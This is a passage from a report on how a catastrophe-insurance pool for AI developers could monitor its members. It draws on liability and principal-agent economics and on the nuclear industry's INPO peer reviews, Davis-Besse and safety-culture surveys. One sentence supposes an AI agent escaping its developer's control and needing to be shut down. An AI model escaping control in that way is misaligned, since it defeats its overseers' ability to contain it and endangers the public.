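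Shavell (1983) formalises this in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A firm spends *x* on care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, *h* is the harm, *y* is the firm's assets and *q* is the chance that victims sue successfully. The firm minimises *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*, while society would want it to minimise *x + p(x)h*. If victims would succeed only half the time, the earlier firm with $5 billion in assets would expect to pay $2.5 billion for $50 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe by one in ten thousand would prevent $5 million of expected harm, but the firm won't buy it because it would save only $250,000.

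A rule requiring the precaution avoids this problem because it applies before any harm occurs. But Shavell assumes that the regulator knows how risks vary across the industry and does not know which firm poses which risk, so it must set one standard for all. The best single standard suits a firm of average danger, which means safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little. A pool of rivals who understand the technology might grade its members better than an outside regulator could, but it would still be partly guessing.

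Shavell finds that combining a safety standard with liability for harm is often best. The standard can then be lower than it would be on its own, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous firms to exceed it. But this advantage disappears once firms can pay only a small enough fraction of the harm. Firms that act as if the harm were $2.5 billion will do no more than a standard designed for $50 billion already requires. A catastrophe pool therefore has to write its standards as if they were the only protection, because it cannot count on fear of lawsuits to make its members do more.

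Detailed rules are easier to check but cover less. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Transportation Research Board, 2018) describes this problem in American pipeline regulation. Inspectors can check documents and equipment against a precise specification. But no authority could list every local danger, so some rules instead tell operators to run a risk management programme suited to their own pipes. Inspectors must then use judgment and trust the operator, and critics worry that operators will follow the required steps without making a serious effort to reduce risk.

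### How often to check

Under a negligence rule, courts examine a firm's conduct only after harm, whereas regulators ordinarily check it whether or not harm occurs. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that this makes negligence cheaper to enforce. Holmstrom mentions a similar way to save money, investigating only when the outcome is bad enough. If only a catastrophe triggered an investigation, however, the pool would investigate about once a century, and too late. Investigating after near misses instead would give members another reason not to report them. So the pool needs some inspections that do not depend on events.

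An inspection regime deters a member from skipping a precaution if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the saving:

*q × F > S*

Suppose a member saves $5 million a year by skipping a set of tests and has a 10% chance of being caught each year. On average, it will be caught after ten years, having saved $50 million, so the penalty must be at least $50 million just to cancel the savings.

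Holmstrom notes that when checks reveal effort exactly and high penalties are possible, even a tiny chance of a check is enough to secure effort. In practice, the law, the contract and a pool member's assets limit what it will pay. A member of a voluntary pool would also leave rather than pay more than its membership is worth. At the prices insurers quoted to Trout, $500 million of AI catastrophe cover would cost $30–50 million a year, so a $50 million penalty would equal at least a year's premium.

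*Monitoring and Supervision in the Economic Analysis of Safety and Security* (Visscher, 2006) describes the same difficulty with lawsuits. Higher damages can in principle make up for a low chance of conviction, but many countries don't allow punitive damages, and a firm that cannot pay the larger sum will ignore it. When the penalty cannot be raised, deterrence requires a higher chance of detection. The table shows the break-even point for the $5 million saving, assuming that a visit uncovers the omission 40% of the time.

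| Highest possible penalty | Chance of detection needed each year | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | One every four years |
| $20 million | 25% | Five every eight years |
| $10 million | 50% | More than one a year |
| $5 million | 100% | No number is enough |

The visits must also be unpredictable. A member that knows its inspection will come every fourth year can skip the tests in the other three.

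Careful members sometimes fail inspections too, so the penalty needed depends on the difference between the failure rates of careless and careful members. In the surprise drill, a careless member is 30 percentage points more likely to fail, so a penalty of about $17 million would offset the $5 million saved by being careless. With the staffing figure, the difference is only ten points, so the penalty would have to be $50 million, and careful members would pay it in 45% of years. The pool could refund the money through lower premiums, but few firms would accept that much risk even if they were careful. For this practical reason, little money should depend on weak signals, even though they have some value under the informativeness principle.

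If the cap is too low for any inspection schedule to work, the pool can reduce what a member saves by skipping the precaution by paying for the precaution. Economists have made the same case for subsidising home fire extinguishers, because people with fire insurance buy too few. But these payments can weaken members' own efforts. In *On Safeguards and Incentives*, Bourlès, Henriet and Sinclair-Desgagné model a principal who can invest in safeguards that stop a failure from becoming a disaster. The more the principal invests, the less effort the agent makes to avoid failures. However, when a rule forces the principal to provide more safeguards than it would choose, safeguards can increase without any fall in effort.

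### How much money to attach

So far, raising the amount at stake has only increased care, as it does when a member has a single task. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes moving from single-task models to a broader view in which people have several tasks and firms use many tools besides pay.

The main advance came from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests did not measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, the case for rewarding one task weakens as the other tasks competing for the agent's attention become harder to measure. If an unmeasured task is essential, the best contract can be a fixed payment with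 no incentive, even for an agent who doesn't mind risk.

A pool has the same problem if it rewards members for producing documents. Suppose a member has ten units of money to spend on safety. Each unit spent on undocumented checking, such as having an engineer follow up an odd result, cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Each unit spent on documented work, such as writing another formal report, cuts it by 0.02 points. A catastrophe would cost the member itself 500 units.

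Without a discount, a unit of undocumented checking saves the member 0.5 units of expected loss (0.1% of 500) and a unit of documented work saves it 0.1. The member therefore spends its whole budget on undocumented checking, and the risk falls by one percentage point. If the pool then offers a premium discount of 0.4 for each documented unit, the two kinds of work are worth the same to the member. Above 0.4, the member moves its whole budget to documented work, and the risk falls by only 0.2 percentage points.

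If there are five members and they share losses equally, the catastrophe costs the pool 2,500 units. The lost 0.8 points of risk reduction then cost the pool 20 units a year in expected losses, and it also pays more than four units in discounts. The pool has paid the member to become more dangerous, even though the member's file looks better than ever.

The example assumes that the discount doesn't lead the member to spend more than ten units. Spending more would require a discount of at least 0.9, because an extra documented unit costs 1 and saves the member only 0.1 in expected loss. The member would then need 50 documented units to match the safety that ten units of checking gave before. The example also assumes that all units of checking are equally useful. If the first five cut the risk by 0.15 points each and the next five by 0.05 each, a discount of 0.41 would displace only the last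 five, and the total risk reduction would be 0.85 points. But distortion would begin at a discount of 0.15, well below the earlier threshold.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's mathematics gives a more general test. When the pool can measure the documented work without error, the best reward for each unit is

*B₁ − B₂ × k*

where *B₁* is the benefit of another unit of documented work, *B₂* is the benefit of another unit of undocumented work, and *k* is how much undocumented work each documented unit displaces. For the pool of five, *B₁* is 0.5 and *B₂* is 2.5, so the reward should fall to zero once a documented unit displaces a fifth of a unit of checking. If the two kinds of work help each other, *k* is negative and the reward should be larger. The pool should therefore prefer documents that a member can produce only by doing the real work. The raw log of a test is a better thing to reward than a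 policy describing how the member conducts tests.

A pool can also keep documentation and checking from competing. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest. Similarly, a member could pay for documentation from a separate budget that can't use money meant for checking.

Another remedy is to make each member bear more of its own losses. In the example, a discount starts to distort when it reaches 0.08% of the member's own loss, which is 0.4 for a loss of 500 units. Doubling the loss to 1,000 raises this threshold to 0.8. Spreading the same catastrophe over 95 members instead of five lowers the threshold to about 0.02, so large pools with small individual shares should be the most cautious about paying for documents.

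The extra loss need not depend on the size of the accident if care affects only the chance of one. Holmstrom shows that in this case, if the insurer is risk neutral, the best policy charges a fixed deductible. Bourlès and colleagues reach a similar result, in which the agent ends up equally well off after a bad outcome and a very bad one. Neither result applies to a developer that can also limit the damage, for example by shutting down an escaped agent quickly. That developer should pay more when the damage is greater.

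### Should the monitor share the loss?

Inspectors' effort is also hard to see. An inspector who skims the records saves time and loses nothing unless a catastrophe follows. Feess and Hege (2001), in *Safety Regulation and Monitor Liability*, study how to divide a loss among several parties that should each have caught the danger. One of their examples is diethylstilbestrol, a drug that about 200 companies sold to pregnant women between 1941 and 1971 and that caused cancer in some of their daughters. Thorough testing by any one company would have prevented this harm.

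In their rule for two monitors, each starts with half of the loss *X* and then pays more or less depending on how careful each of them was:

*payment by monitor 1 = (X/2) × (1 + r₂ − r₁)*

Here *r* is the monitor's expected chance of missing the fault divided by its actual chance, so it is above 1 if the monitor was more careful than expected. Suppose the loss is $100 million and monitor 2 was exactly as careful as expected. If monitor 1 was twice as likely as expected to miss the fault, *r₁* is 0.5, and monitor 1 pays $75 million while monitor 2 pays $25 million. If monitor 1 was half as likely as expected to miss it, *r₁* is 2, and monitor 2 pays the full $100 million. The payments always add up to the loss, yet on average each monitor gains the full value of any harm that its extra effort prevents, whereas an equal split would give it only half.

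Feess and Hege suggest that courts could estimate the ratios from how often a monitor checked compared with how often it should have. This makes the rule practical, but a monitor could raise its count by making many quick visits, and documents have the same problem. The rule also assumes that checks are independent, but assessors who run the same tests will miss the same faults.

A separate inspection company with $20 million in assets could not pay a meaningful share of a $50 billion loss, so liability would affect it very little. Members who inspect each other could pay, and they have already agreed to share the loss. The pool could collect the same total but charge members that inspected badly more and members that inspected well less. An insurer that both inspects and pays claims, as American Nuclear Insurers does, also has its own money at stake.

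Relieving the inspected member of its share in return would be a mistake. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's *Least-Cost Avoidance* shows that when either of two parties could prevent an accident, placing responsibility on the one that could do so more cheaply is not always best. Liability may also have a drawback that Feess and Hege's model omits, because an inspector that records a fault it overlooked last year would be creating evidence against itself.

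### Members who misjudge the odds

These models assume that members know the probabilities and choose whatever minimizes their costs plus expected losses. In Holmstrom's model, the principal and agent agree on how effort changes the odds, and in Shavell's basic model, firms know exactly how much harm they could cause. No frontier AI developer or pool knows how much another month of testing would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

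Shavell extends his model to cover a danger that affects all firms and that the regulator understands better than they do. If firms underestimate it, they take even less care, and the regulator can correct this with a stricter standard. But the correction depends on the regulator being right, and in AI the people who understand the dangers best may work for the developers.

How strongly inspections deter a member depends on the chance of detection it expects. If it believes the chance is 2% when it is really 10%, it expects a $50 million penalty to cost it only $1 million on average, less than the $5 million saving. An executive's incentives can also differ from the firm's, because one who cuts the tests and leaves after three years has a 73% chance of going before anyone finds out.

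Misjudgment matters most for the premium discount. Suppose a member underestimates the danger, as Trout expects of the most successful developers, and believes that undocumented checking and documented work each prevent a tenth as much risk as they do. It would estimate that a unit of checking saves 0.05 units of expected loss and a unit of documented work saves 0.01. With a discount of 0.1, which looks harmless on the pool's own figures, the member would then move its whole budget into documented work.

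## How the nuclear industry reviews its members' practices on site

Paying members for documents can pull them away from the undocumented checking that prevents accidents. A pool can reduce this problem by sending people who know the work to watch members do it. American reactor owners have done so since December 1979, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012), a study of nuclear power and banking, quotes Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told his fellow chief executives that each licence holder was "a hostage of every other licensee". He was worried about more than the accident bills that owners share under the Price-Anderson Act. Utilities can make electricity in other ways, so one more accident might have closed every reactor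 in the country.

Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO ever since. It has 22 members, according to its chapter in the national report that the NRC published in May 2026. Its budget of about $110 million comes mainly from dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors a member has. The budget works out to about $1.2 million a year for each American reactor, though some of it pays for training courses and work abroad. That is close to the average 2025 premium for American Nuclear Insurers' $500 million liability policy, which the NRC puts at about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor.

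INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO executive. INPO also expected members to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, so many of the people who review a plant normally work at another operator's plant.

The companies that INPO evaluates also control it, since its board consists mostly of their chief executives. Taylor and Wolak report that the founders first wanted directors from outside the industry but dropped the idea because utilities might not have accepted such a board's authority. Outsiders instead sit on an advisory council of 10 to 15 people.

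### What happens during an evaluation

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years, alternating between large and small reviews. The large reviews follow the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry set up after the Chernobyl accident and whose Atlanta centre INPO runs. They usually involve teams of 18 to 25 experts. The small reviews, called "continuum site visits", began in 2021 and can involve as few as four people: the INPO employee who follows the plant all year, a specialist in how organisations work, an INPO representative for the final meeting and a host peer from the industry. Weaker plants get bigger teams.

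Before arriving, the team analyses the operating data that the plant sends INPO every month and the plant's reports of equipment failures and mistakes. (Plants must file the most urgent reports within six working days.) Some evaluators also visit early to watch the plant during a refuelling outage or another busy period, when people are more likely to cut corners.

In a key part of the visit, evaluators watch operating crews handle abnormal conditions and emergencies in a simulator. This shows a pool how a crew might respond to an accident that has never happened, which a loss record cannot show. Where they can, evaluators on the larger reviews also watch reactor startups and shutdowns, fire drills and emergency exercises. They look at maintenance, engineering, chemistry, training and radiation protection, and at how well these departments work together. They also examine the plant's quality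 assurance, leadership and safety culture.

The team compares what it sees with INPO's "performance objectives and criteria", which cover 15 areas and are often stricter than the federal rules that NRC inspectors check plants against. Where a plant falls well short of the standard, the team writes an "area for improvement", a formal record of the gap and its causes. For example, if several crews silenced an alarm in the simulator without checking the instrument behind it, the record would describe the habit and trace it to a cause, such as poor training or supervisors who let it pass. Smaller visits produce "areas of concern" instead.

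The team then gives the plant an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5. It also judges whether the plant's performance is likely to last, and INPO's managers forecast how each of 13 areas will develop over the next six months.

At the exit meeting, the team presents the results to the utility's chief executive in person. Evaluators often add impressions they could not prove, such as a sense that engineers have stopped arguing with managers. An insurer could not use such a comment in a premium formula, but an executive can use it to deal with a problem before it affects the plant.

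INPO expects the member to fix every problem in the report and checks that it has done so. Between visits, an INPO employee responsible for about six plants sends each plant's leaders a summary of its performance twice a quarter. INPO also puts plants into categories that determine how closely it follows them. These range from "Monitoring" for the best plants to "Full Monitoring" for those that need a recovery plan, and "Full Monitoring" includes a "Special Focus" group. If a member doesn't respond, INPO can go to its chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership, but only the NRC can order a reactor to close.

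INPO also evaluates each company's head office every six years, with a follow-up about halfway through. This matters because the managers who cut a plant's maintenance budget may not work at the plant.

Evaluators on loan from other plants know where to look, but they may be lenient because someone from the plant they are reviewing could one day evaluate theirs. The visits also follow a known cycle, so a plant can prepare for them. The early visits and the monthly data limit how much it can hide, but neither is as effective as a surprise inspection.

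Just under 70% of plants were in INPO's lowest-engagement category in January 2026, according to Gallier. The regulator's ratings distinguish much less between plants. According to the NRC, 90 of 95 reactors reached the top performance category for 2025 and the other five were in the second, so a pool cannot use these ratings to tell those 90 reactors apart. The two figures are not exactly comparable, since INPO's includes some foreign plants. INPO wants 90% of plants in its best category by 2030. If it reaches that goal, a pool will learn less from its categories than it does now, whether or not the plants have improved.

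### Ranking plants in front of their chief executives

INPO's grades matter more because it shows every plant's grade to all the chief executives at an annual meeting. Joseph Rees describes the meeting in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which Taylor and Wolak quote at length. INPO's president would show the companies by name, starting with those that had earned a 1, which received praise and a plaque. He then worked down to those with fours and fives, and a frank discussion of their problems followed. One chief executive told Rees that seeing the ranking "hits you right between the eyeballs", and called the method "management by embarrassment".

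Attendance was compulsory in 2010, and executives of weak plants had to explain their problems and plans to their peers, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*. Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, said: "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

The ranking puts pressure on the executive who sets the budget as well as on the company. An executive who cuts safety tests and leaves after three years will probably be gone before anyone imposes a fine, but will still see the plant evaluated at least once and attend about three of these meetings.

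Embarrassment also costs the pool almost nothing, which is useful in the earlier example of a member that saves $5 million a year by skipping tests. If visits come every two years and each has a 40% chance of uncovering the omission, the chance of detection is 20% a year, and a fine would have to exceed $25 million to deter the member. A voluntary association would struggle to collect that much, but it can make the member's chief executive stand up in front of 21 other chief executives.

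INPO has sometimes gone further and pressed owners to shut a plant or delay its restart. A 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $1.2 million a day if it sells power at $50 per megawatt-hour, which was near the average price in American markets when Taylor and Wolak wrote. A three-week closure would cost its owner about $25 million in revenue, as much as the fine.

### How findings reach insurance premiums

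Insurance gives a plant a direct financial reason to do well in inspections, but the amounts seem small. Engineers inspect plants for American Nuclear Insurers, and their inspections help set premiums through the insurer's Engineering Rating Factor. They also recommend ways to make losses less likely or less severe. The insurer's *Engineering for Safety* describes these inspections as a supplement to those of the NRC and INPO.

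The size of the premium limits the factor's effect. If, for illustration, the best plants paid 20% less than the average and the worst 20% more, the gap at a site with one reactor would be $440,000 a year, less than a tenth of the $5 million in the example. Even doubling the premium would add only $1.1 million.

INPO's grades probably have more influence on property insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the mutual that insures the plants themselves, reviews members' INPO reports for anything that could affect whether it will insure them. The members have instructed INPO to give NEIL these reports and other data. In its chapter for the NRC, INPO also states that evaluation results affect members' insurance rates, but it gives no formula or amounts. Gudgel's finding that premiums and safety measures are related is consistent with this, but it cannot show how much an INPO grade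 affects premiums.

NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001) for the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, had an annual premium of $1,323,600. It also allowed NEIL to demand another $6,618,000, five times the premium, as a retrospective charge. NEIL can now demand ten times the annual premium, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*, though it has never done so. Members must keep an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral, which reduces the risk that a member cannot pay when the others need its money.

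The most that NEIL can charge a member afterwards is a multiple of its premium, so a surcharge for poor performance raises both amounts. If NEIL had raised the South Texas premium by 20%, the plant would have paid about $265,000 more that year. With today's multiple of ten, the most that NEIL could demand from it afterwards would also have risen by $2.6 million. This makes careless members bear a larger share of everyone's losses, but it is still a small incentive for a company that owns a reactor. NEIL could presumably influence a plant far more by refusing to insure it, since the NRC requires property insurance at every site.

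### Peach Bottom

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the usual pressure failed for a long time. Taylor and Wolak, again drawing on Rees, report that INPO evaluators found managers unwilling to enforce standards and a head office that did not support the necessary changes. A year later, evaluators again found serious problems. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's owner, and met privately with him and his colleagues, but evaluators still found many problems at the next evaluation.

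INPO then set up a panel of people from the industry to examine the company's response. The panel harshly criticised senior management, and the board pushed the company's top managers into early retirement. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms, and the plant's safety and reliability improved.

The company was under pressure from the NRC as well as INPO, although industry observers often cite the case as the first proof that INPO could hold a member to its recommendations. The NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down in March 1987, after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the company could not restart the plant until it had satisfied the regulator. The directors may have learned whom to blame from their peers' critical report, and they had an urgent reason to act because the closed plant was earning nothing.

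The episode also shows how slowly persuasion can work. INPO had identified senior managers' attitude as the central problem at least a year before anything changed, and the plant kept operating in the meantime. A pool that relies on persuasion needs to decide in advance how many bad evaluations it will accept before it asks someone with legal power to step in.

### Candour and publicity

INPO originally circulated its evaluation reports throughout the industry, hoping to shame weak plants into improving. Rees read dozens of these reports and found them tactful and restrained. Chief executives worried about frank criticism of their plants circulating, and INPO, which depended on them, softened its language. It later restricted each report to the plant's owner. James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, said that the change led to more open discussion of problems. INPO was judging its own policy,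 but the claim is plausible because evaluators have less reason to be diplomatic when only the plant's owner will read the report.

The present arrangement gives different people different amounts of information:

| Who | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The plant's owner | The full report, the grade and the evaluators' spoken impressions |
| Other members' chief executives | The grades, at a closed meeting |
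| NEIL | Copies of evaluation reports and other data |
| The NRC | Some of the operating data, and a chance to watch evaluations if the member agrees |
| The public | No results for individual plants |

INPO also forbids members to share reports outside their companies or use the information for competitive advantage, and it expects them to keep INPO documents out of lawsuits. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it tells the owner first and makes sure the NRC finds out if the owner does not report it. Evaluators can therefore promise confidentiality to staff, but they cannot promise that INPO will conceal violations of the law.

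Plant owners can learn from problems at other plants even though evaluations of individual plants are confidential. INPO analyses events from all the plants, such as pump failures, and issues reports on them. Members must act on the recommendations in the two most serious categories.

In France, better-funded local commissions, which publicise their findings, led plants to declare more events. This seems to favour publicity, but the law already required plants to declare those events. Publicity can make it harder to omit a required event and still discourage a colleague from writing that a plant's leaders tolerate shortcuts. A pool might reasonably publish counts of specified incidents and keep evaluators' judgments private.

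The liability rule affects how much a frank peer report could hurt the company under review. Where victims must prove negligence, the report could help them win. Under strict liability it would do less damage in court, and a pool might be able to share it more widely, though it could still harm the company's reputation.

Confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking the evaluators. For example, INPO aims to halve the number of "consequential events", its term for precursors to more serious events, from the 2021 level. Its chapter for the NRC calls this target "challenging". A year later, Jeff Place, the executive whom Gallier interviewed, said that the industry had beaten every annual target. Both statements could be true if the later targets are harder, but an outsider would need INPO's figures to tell. Members of the pool have a milder version of this problem, because they see each other's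 grades but not the reports behind them.

### Did the reviews make plants safer?

American reactors became far more reliable after 1979. The fleet produced less than 50% of its maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010, according to Taylor and Wolak. They call INPO a major factor but do not estimate how much of the improvement it caused.

The most useful evidence they cite is *Learning by Accident?* (1996), by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, who studied how long reactors ran before an unplanned outage. At any given moment, a reactor was less likely to have an outage after Three Mile Island. The risk was already falling as plants gained experience, but it fell faster after the accident, and the plants with the highest risk beforehand improved most.

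One would expect that pattern if peers put pressure on the weakest plants. However, some of those plants had probably been unlucky as well as badly run, and unlucky plants tend to improve without help. The regulator also changed its oversight after the accident. Since INPO and the new regulation reached all plants at about the same time, there was no comparison group of similar plants without them.

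INPO's own index of plant performance is weaker evidence. The index combines measures such as output, unplanned energy losses and automatic shutdowns. Its average nearly doubled between 1995 and 2004, according to a 2007 study by Kadak and Matsuo that Taylor and Wolak cite. INPO had already been evaluating plants for about 15 years by 1995, so its arrival cannot explain a sudden improvement at that point, though its continuing work may have contributed.

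Two other changes fit those years better. The industry consolidated, from 45 companies operating reactors in 1995 to 25 by about 2012, and the companies that expanded brought their own operating methods to the plants they took over. Owners also gained more from keeping reactors running. In 1988, California fixed the price of electricity from the Diablo Canyon plant well above the cost of running it, so every extra hour of operation earned money, and other states adopted similar schemes. Later, many plants began to sell power in competitive wholesale markets.

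These rival explanations are less convincing for the years just after the accident, because most of the consolidation and the new pricing came later. The early fall in outages is therefore better evidence that INPO helped than the later rise in its index, although we can't tell how much of the fall was due to INPO and how much to the regulator.

Outages also measure reliability, which owners want anyway because a stopped reactor earns nothing. A pool is concerned with catastrophes, and what helps a plant run without interruption may not help prevent one. Taylor and Wolak worry about this conflict in wholesale markets. A 1,000-megawatt reactor with running costs of $15 per megawatt-hour makes about $40,000 an hour when power sells for $55. At the $3,000 that prices reached in Texas in 2011, the same reactor would make nearly $3 million an hour. An owner who suspected a fault on such a day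 would have a strong reason to keep running, and doing so would improve the plant's reliability figures until something broke.

### The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water inside. Nobody was hurt and no radiation escaped, but the NRC later classified the event as a significant precursor, its most serious grade of near miss.

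The damage had developed over several years, long enough for more than one routine evaluation. Yet the NRC's performance indicators for the plant were green, the best of four colours. These indicators counted events such as unplanned shutdowns and failures of safety equipment, and a hole growing under the insulation would cause neither unless the lining gave way.

INPO's index had the same weakness, because a corroding reactor that keeps running scores well on output, energy losses and automatic shutdowns. The average score nearly doubled over a decade that included the years when the corrosion hole was growing.

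INPO's grade for the plant is harder to establish, because the institute keeps such results private. If the grade was good, the evaluators had missed the most serious problem at any American reactor since Three Mile Island. If it was poor, INPO had noticed that something was wrong, but its pressure had not made the owner clean and inspect the lid properly. Either way, peer review did not prevent the damage, which a repair crew found. The difference matters to a pool, which would need better inspections if reviewers were missing problems, but stronger penalties if members were ignoring warnings.

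The industry already knew of the danger. In 1998, owners of this type of reactor had set up a programme on deteriorating materials. In 2003, INPO began special visits to look for leaks and corrosion in reactor cooling systems, in response to what its chapter for the NRC describes as several notable events at unnamed plants. INPO similarly began reviewing electrical generators in 2004, after failures had doubled in four years. It suspended those reviews when performance improved and resumed monitoring in 2016 when new problems appeared. Responding to failures works for generators, which fail often enough to give warning and rarely threaten the public, but a pool trying to prevent catastrophes cannot wait for them to happen before deciding what to review.

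INPO's methods have changed a great deal since 2002. Its staff now follow each plant's data throughout the year, which should help them notice a gradual decline if it shows up in the data. INPO also now decides how closely to examine a plant partly by its past performance, so that it can concentrate on weak plants. As a result, a plant with an excellent record and a hidden fault would get the smallest team, and its next full review, by 18 to 25 people, would then be about two years away.

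## Judging a member's internal culture

While the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor corroded, people at the plant must have decided many times how closely to look at it, mostly with no outside inspector present. A team that spends two weeks at a plant every two years is there for about 2% of the days. On the other days, an engineer decides whether to mention an odd reading, and a manager decides whether it justifies delaying a restart. Safety culture means the shared values and habits that determine whether people put safety first when it conflicts with speed or profit. A pool wants to measure it because it affects the many decisions that no inspector sees.

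The term came into use after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, when an international group of nuclear safety advisers concluded that good procedures were not enough without a "nuclear safety culture". According to J. N. Sorensen's research survey for the NRC, *Safety Culture* (2002), the group did not define the term until 1991. The group then described culture as largely intangible but said it produced tangible signs that assessors could use to test what lay underneath. A decade later, Sorensen concluded that researchers still needed to identify reliable indicators.

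### What assessors look for

INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) lists ten traits. INPO and the NRC had used different terms for the same things, which confused the plants, so the two agreed on a common list.

| Trait | What assessors look for |
|---|---|
| Personal accountability | People take responsibility for safety and know who is in charge of what |
| Questioning attitude | People stop when conditions are uncertain and challenge assumptions |
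| Safety communication | Information flows up as well as down, and staff speak candidly to auditors and regulators |
| Leadership accountability | Leaders provide enough people and equipment, visit working areas and reward safe conduct |
| Decision-making | Someone has to show that an action is safe before it goes ahead |
| Respectful work environment | Managers encourage differing professional opinions and resolve them promptly |
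| Continuous learning | The organisation studies its own experience and that of others |
| Problem identification and resolution | Staff report even minor problems, and the organisation fixes them |
| Environment for raising concerns | Staff can raise concerns without fear, including through a channel independent of their managers |
| Work processes | The organisation plans and controls work so that it stays safe |

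An assessor can use documents to check some cultural traits, such as whether a developer has an independent channel for raising concerns. Other traits show only when safety conflicts with another goal. Suppose an AI developer has announced a release date and a test for dangerous capabilities gives an ambiguous result. Under INPO's standard for decisions, the developer delays the release until someone shows that the model is safe. At another developer with the same written policy, the person who wants a delay might have to prove that the model is dangerous.

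INPO advises leaders to follow trends in their own organisation's culture rather than its absolute level. That suits a manager trying to improve one plant, but a pool that sets premiums has to compare its members.

### Four instruments and how each misleads

Assessors observe meetings, run anonymous surveys, interview staff and read records of concerns staff have raised. In *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process*, Carroll describes how the engineering department of an American nuclear plant combined several of these methods in 1996. Carroll, a management professor at MIT, was on the project team.

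The project began after a vice president noticed that some engineers seemed unwilling to speak when the whole department met, and heard privately that a couple of managers intimidated people. He took this seriously because the NRC had recently closed the three reactors at the Millstone plant, partly over allegations that managers there harassed employees who raised concerns.

Observing a meeting shows who speaks, whether junior staff contradict senior staff, and how managers react when they do. But silence can mean fear, agreement or boredom. Here it could also have meant resentment, because the company had cut engineering jobs in a reorganisation the year before. An outside assessor would see fewer meetings than a vice president does, and staff could prepare for the ones the assessor attended.

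The team then sent an anonymous questionnaire to all 130 people in the department, and 115 replied. One of its 45 statements was "Too many people at the plant are worried about being blamed for mistakes", and 85% agreed. This was the least favourable answer in the survey. Carroll points out that this could mean that managers blame people too readily, that people worry too much, or that the department makes too many mistakes.

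Surveys reveal things that people will not say aloud and can show how differently groups see the same workplace. Among supervisors and managers, 91% agreed that the plant fixed problems with procedures promptly, compared with 48% of everyone else. Half of all respondents said that senior management made workers uncomfortable about raising concerns, but that average hides the difference between design engineers (65%) and the nuclear fuels group (11%).

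To find out what the answers meant, the team interviewed supervisors and other employees separately, in groups of four to ten. The interviewers took notes only on a flip chart that everyone could see. Some engineers said that after the job cuts they feared any mistake on their record would count against them in the next round. The team could not tell whether this fear was justified.

Interviews can show why someone gave an answer, which a rating scale can't, but they are not anonymous. These interviews were also voluntary, so the people with the most to fear may have declined. The result also depends on how the interviewers interpret the answers.

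Despite the 85% figure, the team concluded that the department's safety culture was "essentially healthy". A pool that set premiums from the worst answer would have charged more to a department that its closest observers thought sound. But their verdict may have been too generous, since the vice president who commissioned the project was responsible for the plant. Carroll says there is no established standard for judging whether a safety culture is healthy.

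Records of concerns show what people thought serious enough to report, and an assessor can follow each one to see how long the company took to respond, whether it fixed the problem and whether the person who raised it still works there. As with near misses, a low count may mean that there are few problems or that staff are afraid to report them. Comparing concerns raised internally with those taken to an outside authority helps to tell which. Suppose staff at one plant raise 200 concerns internally and two with the regulator, while staff at another raise ten internally and 12 with the regulator. The second plant has far fewer concerns in total, but its staff seem to have lost trust in their managers.

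### Do survey scores predict safety?

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared survey scores with safety records across almost the whole American nuclear industry. Morrow and Barnes worked for the NRC and Koves for INPO, which owns the survey data.

In the summer of 2010, they invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site to take an online survey. Of the 6,333 people invited, 3,031 responded (48%) and 2,876 gave usable answers. These came from 63 sites, or 97% of those operating, with an average of 46 people per site. Respondents rated statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

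The researchers started with 110 statements and used factor analysis to find groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. They found nine factors: management commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns, decision-making, supervisors' responsibility for safety, questioning attitude, safety communication, personal responsibility, prioritising safety and training quality. They kept 60 statements, averaged the answers for each site and compared the averages with 11 measures of performance for the same year and the next.

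The table gives the correlations with the overall score. A correlation of −1 would mean that higher scores always went with proportionally fewer problems, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. An asterisk means that a correlation at least that strong would appear less than one time in 20 if there were no real relationship.

| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
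| Safety allegations that site staff made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings linked to plant-wide weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Findings of this kind about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Findings of this kind about identifying and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
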